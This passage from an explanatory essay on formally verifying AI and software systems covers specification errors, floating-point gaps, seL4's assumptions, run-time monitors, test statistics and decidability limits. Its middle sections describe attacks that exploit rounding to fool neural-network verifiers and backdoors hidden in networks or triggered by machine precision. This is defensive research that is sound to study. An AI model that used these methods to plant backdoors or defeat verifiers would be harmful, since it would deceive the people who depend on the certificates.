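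Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's paper is correct. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that it was, though they found its 166 pages very hard to read. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That is compatible with the study, but it would mean that the Lean proof does not support the written one.

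The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. But a mathematician who builds on the claim about m + 4 derivatives is relying on something no machine has checked. Engineers could also end up relying on unchecked claims if they read a safety document in English while the proof assistant checks a different argument.

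### Ways to check a specification

Engineers can test a specification by seeding bugs, which means writing programs they know are wrong and checking that the specification rules them out. The function alwaysEmpty is a seeded bug that exposes the faulty sorting specification. Agarwal and colleagues had many realistic bugs to use, because contestants on the site they used try to break each other's programs. When they tested specifications only on valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 76.6% of the problems. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs reduced this to 57.8%.

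Mutation tools automate the process by making small changes to a program, such as replacing ≤ with <, and checking whether the changed program still satisfies the specification. If it does, either the change was harmless or the specification does not constrain that part of the program. Engineers can also delete a condition from the specification. If no test result changes, the condition is redundant or untested.

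A counterexample is a single case that a specification wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of an overly strict specification for a search through a sorted list. It requires each number to be larger than the one before, so it rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Tests of a specification have to cover inputs as well as outputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote a specification that gave the right verdict on every test output but accepted none of the inputs that the program had to handle. A verifier would have approved anything a program did on those inputs, because the specification set no requirements for them.

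A second, independently written specification can reveal a mistake that the writer of the first would miss. Two people or models write the specification separately, and a tool tries to prove the versions equivalent. Wang and colleagues found that this comparison can expose errors in either version. They picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications, and reviewers thought 36 of them might be faulty. One reference lacked a condition, and 11 machine-written versions failed to match it. After the team restored the condition, 10 of the 11 matched. Nair and colleagues found a misplaced condition in a reference specification for the area of a triangle. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the reference accepts 999 as the area, while GPT-5.6 Sol's version correctly requires 3.

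| Check | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded bugs | Conditions too weak to exclude a known mistake | Mistakes that nobody thought to seed |
| Mutation | Parts of a program that the specification does not constrain | Features missing from both program and specification |
| Counterexamples | Invalid cases accepted, or valid ones rejected | Cases that nobody tried |
| Second version | Slips by one author | Misunderstandings that both authors share |
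| Human review | Formulas that are precise but beside the point | Small errors in long or technical formulas |

Only people can say whether a formula captures what they wanted, so human review is hard to replace, but it is not very consistent. On one sample in Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the translations. The majority also missed two errors that Lean later confirmed. Language models are cheaper reviewers but have similar weaknesses. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of the 191 faulty specifications of its own that it reviewed.

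### Two readings of the evidence

Optimists think the problem is shrinking quickly. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats translating people's intentions into specifications as a research programme with promising early results. For example, output conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs collected from large Java projects. Even an incomplete specification can be useful in this way. The low error rates of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that translation may soon stop being the main difficulty, at least for well-known mathematics.

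Sceptics can reply that these experiments used only requirements that somebody had already made precise, such as textbook theorems and contest problems. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, point out that real components rarely come with such precise requirements. Before proving a queue correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means keeping items in order, never corrupting memory, or something else. Even Tegmark's project to verify Signal, where the properties are mathematical, relies on people to write the specifications.

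The sceptics' point seems right, so the good results are strong evidence only about properties with an exact formula. They provide little evidence about proxies, where even a perfect translation leaves out part of what people want, and none about honesty.

A better test would start from a vague requirement, such as "the agent never reveals private information". Several teams could separately write and publish formal specifications of it. Over the following year, other people who had not seen the specifications would collect cases they consider leaks and ordinary actions they consider harmless. If most of the leaks violated every specification and few of the harmless actions did, the optimists would have shown that the method extends beyond textbook problems. If each specification missed many leaks that the others caught, that would show that careful people can interpret the same requirement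 differently, and a better translator would not help.

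## Does a proof about a model hold for the running system?

Even when a specification expresses exactly what people want, engineers prove it about a model and then run something else. A theorem about a system has the form

A ⇒ G,

where A is the list of assumptions and G is the guarantee. The proof establishes the arrow and gives no evidence for A. If A is false, the theorem is still true, but G may fail. Fetzer's objection to program verification was a version of this point.

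It follows that

P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails),

because G can fail only when some part of A does. With several assumptions, the right-hand side is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so five assumptions that each fail 0.1% of the time support a limit of 0.5%. The system may do better than that, since it can stay safe by luck after an assumption fails, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. For a neural controller, the assumptions start with the arithmetic inside the chip and extend through the surrounding software and hardware to the road and the weather.

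### Rounding

Most proofs about networks treat every value as a real number with unlimited digits. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after each operation. In the small network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1,

we can easily prove that y is positive whenever x₂ is, because y always equals either 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂.

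If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2⁻³⁰ (about a billionth), the exact answer is 2⁻²⁹. But the 32-bit numbers closest to 1 are 1 + 2⁻²³ and 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so 1 + 2⁻³⁰ and 1 − 2⁻³⁰ both round to 1, and the computer returns y = 0. The theorem is therefore false for the program, even though it is correct for real numbers. Switching to 64-bit numbers fixes the result for this input but not for x₂ = 2⁻⁶⁰.

The weaker property y ≥ 0 still holds after rounding, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Rounding can break other properties that look just as safe. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use because it takes less computation than other S-shaped functions, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is 0.9375 for x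 = 15 and 0.93749994 for an x about 0.000003 larger.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020) show in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that these tiny errors can matter. They attacked the results of MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes its constraints to a commercial solver. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they took the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the answer and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until the running network misclassified the image.

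The attack was tried on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same network, all available in the software library PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 attempts. On colour photographs, it worked for 25 of the 32 images when the network used a fast convolution method that rounds more, and for 6 when it used the most resistant method. Whether the certificate was false therefore depended on how the network was computed, which the certificate did not specify.

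The attack failed against CROWN because CROWN's bounds were too loose to certify any of the darkened digits. Jia and Rinard did fool CROWN when they could choose the network's weights. They also warn against trying to fix the problem by verifying a slightly larger region than the one guaranteed, because someone who controls the weights can make the effect of rounding much larger than any such margin.

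An attacker might control the weights if, for example, a company submits its network to an authority for approval. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network built for this situation around the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. A computer gets 1 if it adds the 1 last, but 0 if it adds the 1 to ω first, because the 1 is lost to rounding. The running network added the 1 last, but the solvers MIPVerify relies on lost it to rounding, so MIPVerify missed a whole range of inputs that the network puts in the other class. This happened with all three solvers at all 8,500 settings tested.

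Zombori and colleagues then used this sum as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. The switch turns on when the top left pixel is slightly bright, which never happens in the standard dataset. Very small changes to the weights defend against this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks exist.

A verifier can round its lower limits down and its upper limits up so that they always enclose the exact answer, but the deployed machine may still compute an answer outside them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later work by Szász and colleagues, who planted backdoors triggered by features of the machine, such as the precision of its numbers or the order in which it adds them, rather than by any input.

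For example, suppose a neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic it is 0 if the machine works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but 1 if the machine subtracts first. The network could therefore behave well on the computer where a buyer verifies it and badly on the one that runs it. A verifier whose bounds contain the exact value, 1, can be correct about the network in exact arithmetic and still miss the 0. Szász and colleagues reported that attacks of this kind misled every sound verifier they knew of. They also argued that a verifier covering everything a deployed machine might do would need far more computation.

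The order of additions can even differ between two runs. Graphics processors divide a long sum among many units, and *TAO* (2025) lists merged operations and scheduling among the reasons results vary. So although a trained network is defined as one fixed function, the program that runs it may return slightly different outputs for the same input. Engineers can force a fixed order, but the program then runs somewhat slower. *TAO* describes a protocol that instead allows the variation and accepts a result if each operation is within its own stated limits.

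### What it costs to include rounding

Murray measured how much this matters for a certifier that was itself formally verified and computes in exact fractions. It uses a number L that limits how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. If the margin at x is m, the certifier accepts x for all changes up to distance ε when

m > Lε.

In the small network, L is 2 because y changes fastest where y = 2x₂. At (½, ¼) the margin is ½, so the certifier would accept any ε below ¼, which is exactly the distance to the edge where y reaches 0.

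For three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances ε of around a millionth or less. At the distances people normally use, an attack found no false certificate for any test image. Murray then altered the networks by adding a constant between one and four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding the constant rounds away finer detail that the later subtraction does not restore.

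The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change that altered the answer. The counts for the other two networks were 204 and 370, and all three are minimums because the search can miss cases. Accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, and neither would the certifier, which does not account for rounding.

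Murray's remedy is to require

m > Lε + E,

where E is a proved limit on how much rounding can shift the margin, both at x and at every input within ε of it. No larger value of L would do the same job, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified, with and without an allowance for 32-bit rounding. GPUPoly is an existing verifier, to which Murray gave a generous allowance that understates its rounding error. It also had a smaller region to certify, so the loss within each tool is more informative than the comparison between them.

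| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

For fairly small networks in 32-bit arithmetic, a verifier can properly account for rounding without much sacrifice. Murray's check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop, and it rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. At 16 bits, however, neither it nor GPUPoly certified anything. This is discouraging for verifying language models, which usually run with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

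Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but an unverified Python program produced these figures, so there is a gap between model and running system here too. Verifiers still rarely account for rounding error. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. TorchLean's explicit definition of 32-bit arithmetic is a step towards this, and general-purpose verifiers for C programs can already analyse floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small programs taken from neural networks, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

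### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Even with the arithmetic settled, a verified component has to exchange data with unverified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

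Eleven of the bugs were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that a server receives each request in one piece, so the server crashed when the network delivered a request in several pieces. Verdi also let a client hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which gave other clients the wrong values. If the network duplicated a message, Chapar could apply it twice and replace a newer value with an older one.

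Three more bugs were in the verification tools. Two could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs, in one case when the operating system interrupted the tools at the wrong moment. The last two bugs were in the specifications, one of which left out the requirement that the system carry out each request exactly once.

An agent's shield also depends on unverified code, because some program has to turn the model's text into a tool call before the shield can check it. If the tool then interprets that text differently from the shield, as Verdi's server did with the hidden command, the agent could make a payment that the shield never checked, and a theorem about the shield's rules would not rule this out.

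These edges are also the easiest place to look for faults. In the three distributed systems, they were usually a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of what the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests aimed only at such code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### What seL4 assumes

The original proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel, described in *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, handwritten assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. The developers' list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, explains that users no longer need to trust the compiler on supported processors, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled program matches the verified C code.

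The seL4 website still lists assembly code, boot code, the interface to the machine, the hardware and direct memory access (DMA) as assumptions of the kernel's proof. With DMA, a device such as a network card writes to memory without going through the processor. A faulty card can therefore overwrite the kernel's data even if the kernel enforces its memory protection perfectly. Some computers have a separate unit that restricts where devices can write. Without one, the system's builder has to trust the devices and their drivers or leave them out.

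The interface to the machine includes the caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and a table the processor uses to find data in memory. An error in managing either could let a program keep access to memory that the kernel has taken away. The developers review this code by hand and note that other groups have verified similar code, so these gaps can be closed. The assumption about hardware is broader. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, explains that it means nobody has tampered with the machine, the machine meets its specification, and it runs within its operating conditions, so the proof does not cover an overheated chip.

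A proof can also stop applying when users change a setting, because the seL4 developers have not proved every property for every processor and configuration. A product can therefore run a version of seL4 that has no proof.

### Information that leaks through time

The kernel also has a proof that programs cannot pass information to each other except where a policy allows it. According to slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team worked, this theorem does not cover timing. The theorem also requires DMA to be off and excludes device interrupts.

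In January 2018, researchers published a timing attack called Spectre. It exploits the way modern processors predict the result of a condition and continue running the program before the condition has been evaluated. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data it accessed stays in the cache. An attacker can then time different memory accesses to work out what the data was, including passwords and keys.

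Spectre does not contradict a theorem about what values a program can read, because the processor does discard the values it reads speculatively. The attack leaks them through timing, which the theorem's model does not include. Engineers can add time to the model, but they then need an accurate account of how long each operation takes, which processor makers do not always publish. Rowhammer corrupts stored data by flipping bits, but it also depends on physical behaviour that the usual model leaves out. Both risks were hard for a proof's user to see, because the lists of assumptions did not name them and covered them only with the general statement "the hardware works correctly".

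### Checkers with bugs

Proof assistants are programs too, and the Lean kernel bug of July 2026 was not unusual. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who were verifying a kernel for Coq (now Rocq), wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq.

The main defence is to check each proof with several kernels. People have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times. This is a good argument for trusting proofs written in good faith, but it is weaker against an attacker looking for bugs, who can combine a different one in each kernel, as Kumar did.

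The kernel is probably one of the smaller worries for someone relying on a safety proof. Almost all known kernel bugs require strange definitions that no engineer would write by accident, and rechecking old proofs after a fix takes little work. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately excluded the verifiers' cores from their study, yet found many faults in the few hundred lines of code next to them.

### A runway seen through a camera

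A proof about the running system also depends on assumptions about its surroundings. To prove that a camera-guided vehicle stays on course, a researcher has to specify what the camera will see, and nobody has a formula for that. TaxiNet, a research network from Boeing, is the standard example. It uses images from a camera on an aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its angle to that line. A simple controller then uses these estimates to steer.

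The controller and the aircraft's movement are easy to describe mathematically. The step from position to picture to estimate is harder, and researchers have replaced it in two ways. In the first, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate runway pictures from the aircraft's position and a few other numbers, then analysed the two networks together. Their result covers every picture the second network can generate. How well it applies to a real runway depends on whether those pictures include what a real camera would capture, such as skid marks or the shadow of a building.

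In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues instead replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured errors. For each range of true positions, the table gives the probability of each estimate. They worked out these probabilities by running the network on labelled pictures. A model checker could then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway. This method works for a network of any size because the model checker doesn't use the weights.

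The result is calculated correctly from measured numbers, but any errors in those numbers carry over to it. One weakness is that such a table treats errors in successive pictures as independent once the position is known. Suppose a detector misses its target in 1% of pictures. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. But if low sun causes most of the misses, the sun will still be low in the next picture, and three misses in a row may be nearly as common as one.

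The proof that the car in the cross-wind stays on the road assumes that its position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. If one reading is wrong by 0.5 metres, the same algebra gives a worst case of 3.5 metres from the centre at the next step, which is past the edge of the road at 3 metres. If a camera replaces the sensor, whether the car stays on the road depends on how often an error that large occurs.

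### Detecting that the model is wrong

Engineers can check some assumptions while the system runs. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives a formula for a run-time monitor from a proved model of a moving system. The monitor compares two successive sets of measurements and checks whether any behaviour in the model could lead from the first to the second. As long as every check passes and the measurements are accurate, the safety proof applies to what the real system has done so far.

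For the car with the braking rule, suppose the speed is v and the distance to the obstacle is d at the first measurement, and v⁺ and d⁺ after t seconds. If the car has accelerated at rate a, the monitor checks that

v⁺ = v + at, d⁺ = d − vt − ½at², v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

If the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, it should slow to 7.5 m/s in half a second and travel 4.375 metres. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it would still be moving at 9 m/s and would have travelled 4.75 metres, and the monitor would detect the difference at once.

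Detection may come too late to help. If the obstacle was 15 metres away when the car began to brake, 10.25 metres are left at detection, but at 9 m/s on ice the car needs 9²/(2 × 2) = 20.25 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also derive monitors that check whether a disturbance of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next measurement. These warn earlier, but someone has to supply the limit, which is a further assumption about the world.

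Monitors have two more weaknesses. Real measurements never match the equations exactly, so engineers have to allow some tolerance, and a tolerance wide enough to prevent constant false alarms also misses small departures from the model. A monitor also relies entirely on sensor data. If a camera fails to detect a pedestrian, the measurements are consistent with an empty road, and the monitor raises no alarm.

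### Three thousand trials

Statistics can put a number on an assumption that nobody can prove. Suppose testers drive the car 3,000 times in conditions chosen at random from those it will meet, and the sensor stays within its limit every time. If the chance of a violation on each drive is p, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent drives is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

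If the sensor stays within its limit on all 3,000 test drives, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it breaks the limit on no more than about 0.1% of drives. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the failure rate. One violation in the 3,000 drives would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

A safety proof that relies on this assumption can be flawless and still not support a failure rate below 0.1% per drive, because the proof makes only one step of the argument certain and the weakest step limits the overall guarantee. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

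The proof still makes the testing more useful, because testers can measure the sensor once, partly from recordings, and use the result for every controller that meets the proved specification. Otherwise they would have to repeat the drives for each new version of the controller and count how often the car left the road. If they can also limit the error from the physics of the sensor, they may be able to justify a smaller figure than the trials alone would support.

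The figure depends heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose the 3,000 drives took place over 30 days, 100 a day, and the sensor's errors are caused by weather that lasts all day. The testers then have closer to 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

The 0.1% limit also depends on conditions staying the same as in the trials. If nobody tested the car in snow, the trials don't show how often the sensor fails in snow, and in the worst case it fails on every snowy drive. If 10% of drives are then snowy, the limit for all drives rises to 0.9 × 0.1% + 10%, or about 10.1%. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the car off snowy roads, as long as the car can reliably detect snow.

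The bound limits how often failures occur when conditions arise by chance, so it does not hold against an attacker, who can choose the conditions. For example, a tester could run the network that Zombori and colleagues backdoored on all 10,000 standard test digits without triggering the backdoor, and conclude that it affects fewer than about 0.03% of inputs. An attacker can trigger it every time by brightening one pixel. The assumptions in a security proof therefore have to cover everything an attacker can do, however unlikely it would be by accident.

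### Is the remainder small enough to check?

Defenders of verification can point out that the proved parts of the distributed systems held up, and that the bugs were in a small amount of code that people could identify and test. The seL4 team listed its assumptions and then removed one of the largest. These cases support Ammann's argument that written assumptions are better than hidden ones, because testers and people defending a system can start from a written list.

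Critics can reply that some of the listed assumptions are very broad. Assuming that the hardware works correctly meant ruling out flaws such as Spectre and Rowhammer, and assuming that the pictures resemble the test pictures covers every kind of weather, glare and road surface. If the assumptions rest on a few thousand trials, Dickson's view that guarantees about the physical world will be weak follows from the arithmetic above. The defenders seem to have the better argument for claims about software, and the critics for claims about an open environment, because there the proof can be no stronger than the measurements and in many cases nobody has made enough of them.

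Fonseca and colleagues contrast the verified systems with mature unverified ones, in which they found many protocol errors. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the verified systems should instead be compared with systems checked by other methods for the same cost. Neither side has that comparison, which would matter most to someone deciding how to spend money. To get it, two teams could build the same braking system on equal budgets, one using proofs and the other only testing and review, and outsiders could then try to make both fail.

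Records from systems in use would provide evidence that no contest can. Before a fleet of formally verified vehicles goes into service, its operator could publish every assumption behind the proof, along with the monitor, if any, that checks it. Investigators would then classify each accident and near miss by cause. If nearly all failures happened because a listed assumption didn't hold, and an alarm came early enough to act on, that would be strong evidence for the defenders. Frequent failures from unlisted causes would support the critics, even if no theorem turned out to be false.

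## What logic and computation rule out

Theorems about what algorithms can do set limits that no amount of effort can overcome, but people often cite them for more than they establish. Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every program. An algorithm exists for others, but it may take too long to be practical. Nobody has yet found a way to write many other proofs, but no theorem rules them out. A useful robustness proof for GPT-2 is in this last group, even though the general problem it belongs to may take too long to solve.

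### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none does. "Behaviour" means which outputs the program returns for which inputs, so the theorem does not cover facts about the program's text, such as its length.

Sorting shows why the theorem is true. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program sorts lists correctly. Given a program Q that may or may not stop, we could write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts correctly if Q stops and never returns anything if Q runs forever. The algorithm would therefore reveal whether Q stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

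Despite these limits, an engineer can prove by induction that a particular sorting program works. A tool can take any program as input if it is allowed to answer "unknown". Engineers can also keep to programs they know how to verify, as Omohundro recommends. Lean takes this approach to termination, accepting a recursive function for use in proofs only after confirming that the function stops. It rejects some functions that would stop, and the programmer then has to supply an argument that they stop or rewrite them.

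Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so for real computers these questions are expensive, not impossible.

### Logic puzzles inside a network

A fixed ReLU network is simpler than a general program because it has no loops. An algorithm can always determine whether some input in a given region produces an output in another region, but this problem is NP-complete. If such an input exists, there is short evidence that anyone can check quickly. The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem whose yes answers have such evidence, including many in scheduling and logic.

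The Reluplex paper uses the input itself as the evidence. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out a gap in this argument, which is that nobody had shown that the input has few enough digits to write down. It instead uses a list of which case each ReLU is in, which linear programming can check quickly.

To prove that the problem is hard, researchers turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. Bollig uses this formula as an example:

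(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

The puzzle is to make the whole formula true by choosing true or false for each variable. Each bracket is a clause, and each of its three parts is a literal. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes "not X" as 1 − x. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's literals, the network computes

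1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If all three literals are 0, this is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the result is 1. The network then adds up the clause values. For the inputs (0, 1, 0, 0), the first two clauses are true and the third is false, so the total is 2. Changing the last input to 1 makes the total 3, which solves the puzzle.

The difficulty is that a network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, every literal is ½, and each clause comes to 1 − ReLU(−½) = 1. The network would then report a solution to every formula, including those that have none. To prevent this, the construction adds another output for each input x,

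ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½,

and the specification requires it to be 0. The first two terms give the distance from x to ½, so the output is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The Reluplex developers had used a different formula, and Sälzer and Lange show that it excluded nothing between 0 and 1. Their repaired version completes the proof. A fast verifier that always gave an answer would be a fast solver for 3SAT, and so for every problem with short evidence.

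Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Encoding a formula with n variables and m clauses takes only 2n + m ReLUs, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses fits into 600 ReLUs, twice as many as in an ACAS Xu network. But if engineers cap the number of ReLUs, the work grows only moderately with everything else in the network.

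Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists. Most computer scientists believe that some true statements of this kind have no short proof in any proof system. If they are right, the certificates for some networks must be enormous, whatever solver produces them. This is a worst-case limit, and competition tools still settle most of their benchmark problems because trained networks rarely resemble hard logic puzzles.

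For networks with smooth activation functions, it is not known whether a verification algorithm exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that deciding every question about networks that can use ReLU, the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh, and a logarithmic version of ReLU is equivalent to an open problem of Alfred Tarski's. That problem asks for an algorithm that decides all statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. This matters less in practice, because splitting a bounded region finely enough will prove any property that holds there with some margin.

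### OpenAI's claim about exponential time

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that, in the worst case, solving a 3SAT formula with n variables takes at least 2ˢⁿ steps, for some fixed s greater than 0. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the hypothesis. Hindustan Times reported that the company had released the AI's output so experts could begin to study it, but did not report any independent confirmation.

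NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis. The construction with clauses and ReLUs turns any 3SAT formula into a network, however fast or slow the best algorithm for 3SAT may be. The hypothesis adds an estimate of the running time. If it is false, there might be an algorithm that takes about 2^√n steps, for example, which for 10,000 variables would still be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A fast algorithm for every NP-complete problem would mean that P = NP, which is a much stronger claim than OpenAI's and does not follow from it. Even a large improvement for 3SAT might not help network verifiers, because translating a network into a formula can make the problem much bigger.

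### Models that read text of any length

An image classifier's inputs all have the same size, but the text given to a language model can vary in length. Bollig studies recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a list of stored numbers. He proves that if the text can be any length and the network computes with unlimited digits, no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether any text makes it answer "yes". Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove the same for state-space models, a newer design that also carries stored numbers from one symbol to the next.

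Their proof uses a simple computer with two counters. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether a counter is 0, and with enough steps it can run any program. Alsmann and Lange build a model that reads a supposed record of such a run and accepts it only if every step is legal and the program stops at the end. The model keeps each counter as a running total. If the record starts with "add 1, add 1, subtract 1, test for 0", the total is 1 at the test, so the model rejects it. There is a text the model accepts exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could decide whether such a text exists would again solve Turing's problem.

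*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves a similar result for transformer encoders, which take in a whole text and return a verdict. The proof uses a simplified form of attention restricted to the highest-scoring tokens. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports that Sälzer and others have since extended the result to softmax attention, the usual kind, when numbers have finitely many digits but no fixed limit on how many.

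If a recurrent model uses a fixed number of bits, as real models do, an algorithm can decide whether any text makes it answer "yes". Suppose the model stores ten 16-bit numbers. It has 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, so while reading any text longer than 2¹⁶⁰ symbols it must return to an earlier state. Deleting the text read between the two visits to that state doesn't change the answer. So if any text makes the model answer "yes", some text of at most 2¹⁶⁰ symbols does too, and an algorithm could try them all. This method no longer works if the number of bits grows with the text, even slowly. An 8-bit counter cannot exceed 255, but a counter that can grow needs only about log₂ n bits to count n steps, so it can keep track of a computation of any length.

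The table shows whether an algorithm can always decide if some input makes a model answer "yes".

| Model | Restriction | Is there an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| State-space model or transformer encoder | None | No |
| State-space model or transformer encoder | Bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length | No |
| State-space model whose stored numbers update separately | Fixed number of bits | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
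| Transformer encoder | Fixed number of bits | Yes, NEXPTIME-hard |
| State-space model or transformer encoder | Text of at most n symbols | Yes, NP-complete |

An algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem needs only moderate memory, but probably exponential time. For a NEXPTIME-hard problem, mathematicians have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that every algorithm is slow on some cases. The last row measures the work relative to n itself, and is the most relevant to deployed models because their context is limited. The limits are still large, since a model with 100,000 different tokens and a context of a million tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

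Some of this difficulty may be avoidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* proves that another class of transformers is extremely hard to verify computationally, but the proof relies on transformers that encode very large counters. The paper suggests looking for classes that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to verify. Sälzer and colleagues note that all existing transformer verifiers are incomplete, so theorems about complete methods do not directly limit them.

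### Agents with unlimited memory

A language model that writes intermediate text and then reads it back can use that text as memory. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers with the usual softmax attention can use this memory to run any program, if the text can grow without limit. Earlier proofs covered only a simplified kind of attention. For general inputs, the new proof requires the model to encode how far apart tokens are.

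Rice's theorem also applies to agents that can read and write files of unlimited size, so no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever do something forbidden. If the agent must stop after 1,000 tool calls and each result has a maximum size, the question is decidable, but there are usually far too many cases to try them all.

A shield such as PerMIT avoids the problem without either limit because it doesn't require predicting what the model will do. Rice's theorem rules out a universal method for analysing agents, but engineers can still build an agent whose design makes one property easy to prove.

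### Short proofs from understanding a network

If trying every case takes too long, a proof might use an understanding of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no ReLU layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on this accuracy over all possible inputs, a more global property than robustness around a few examples.

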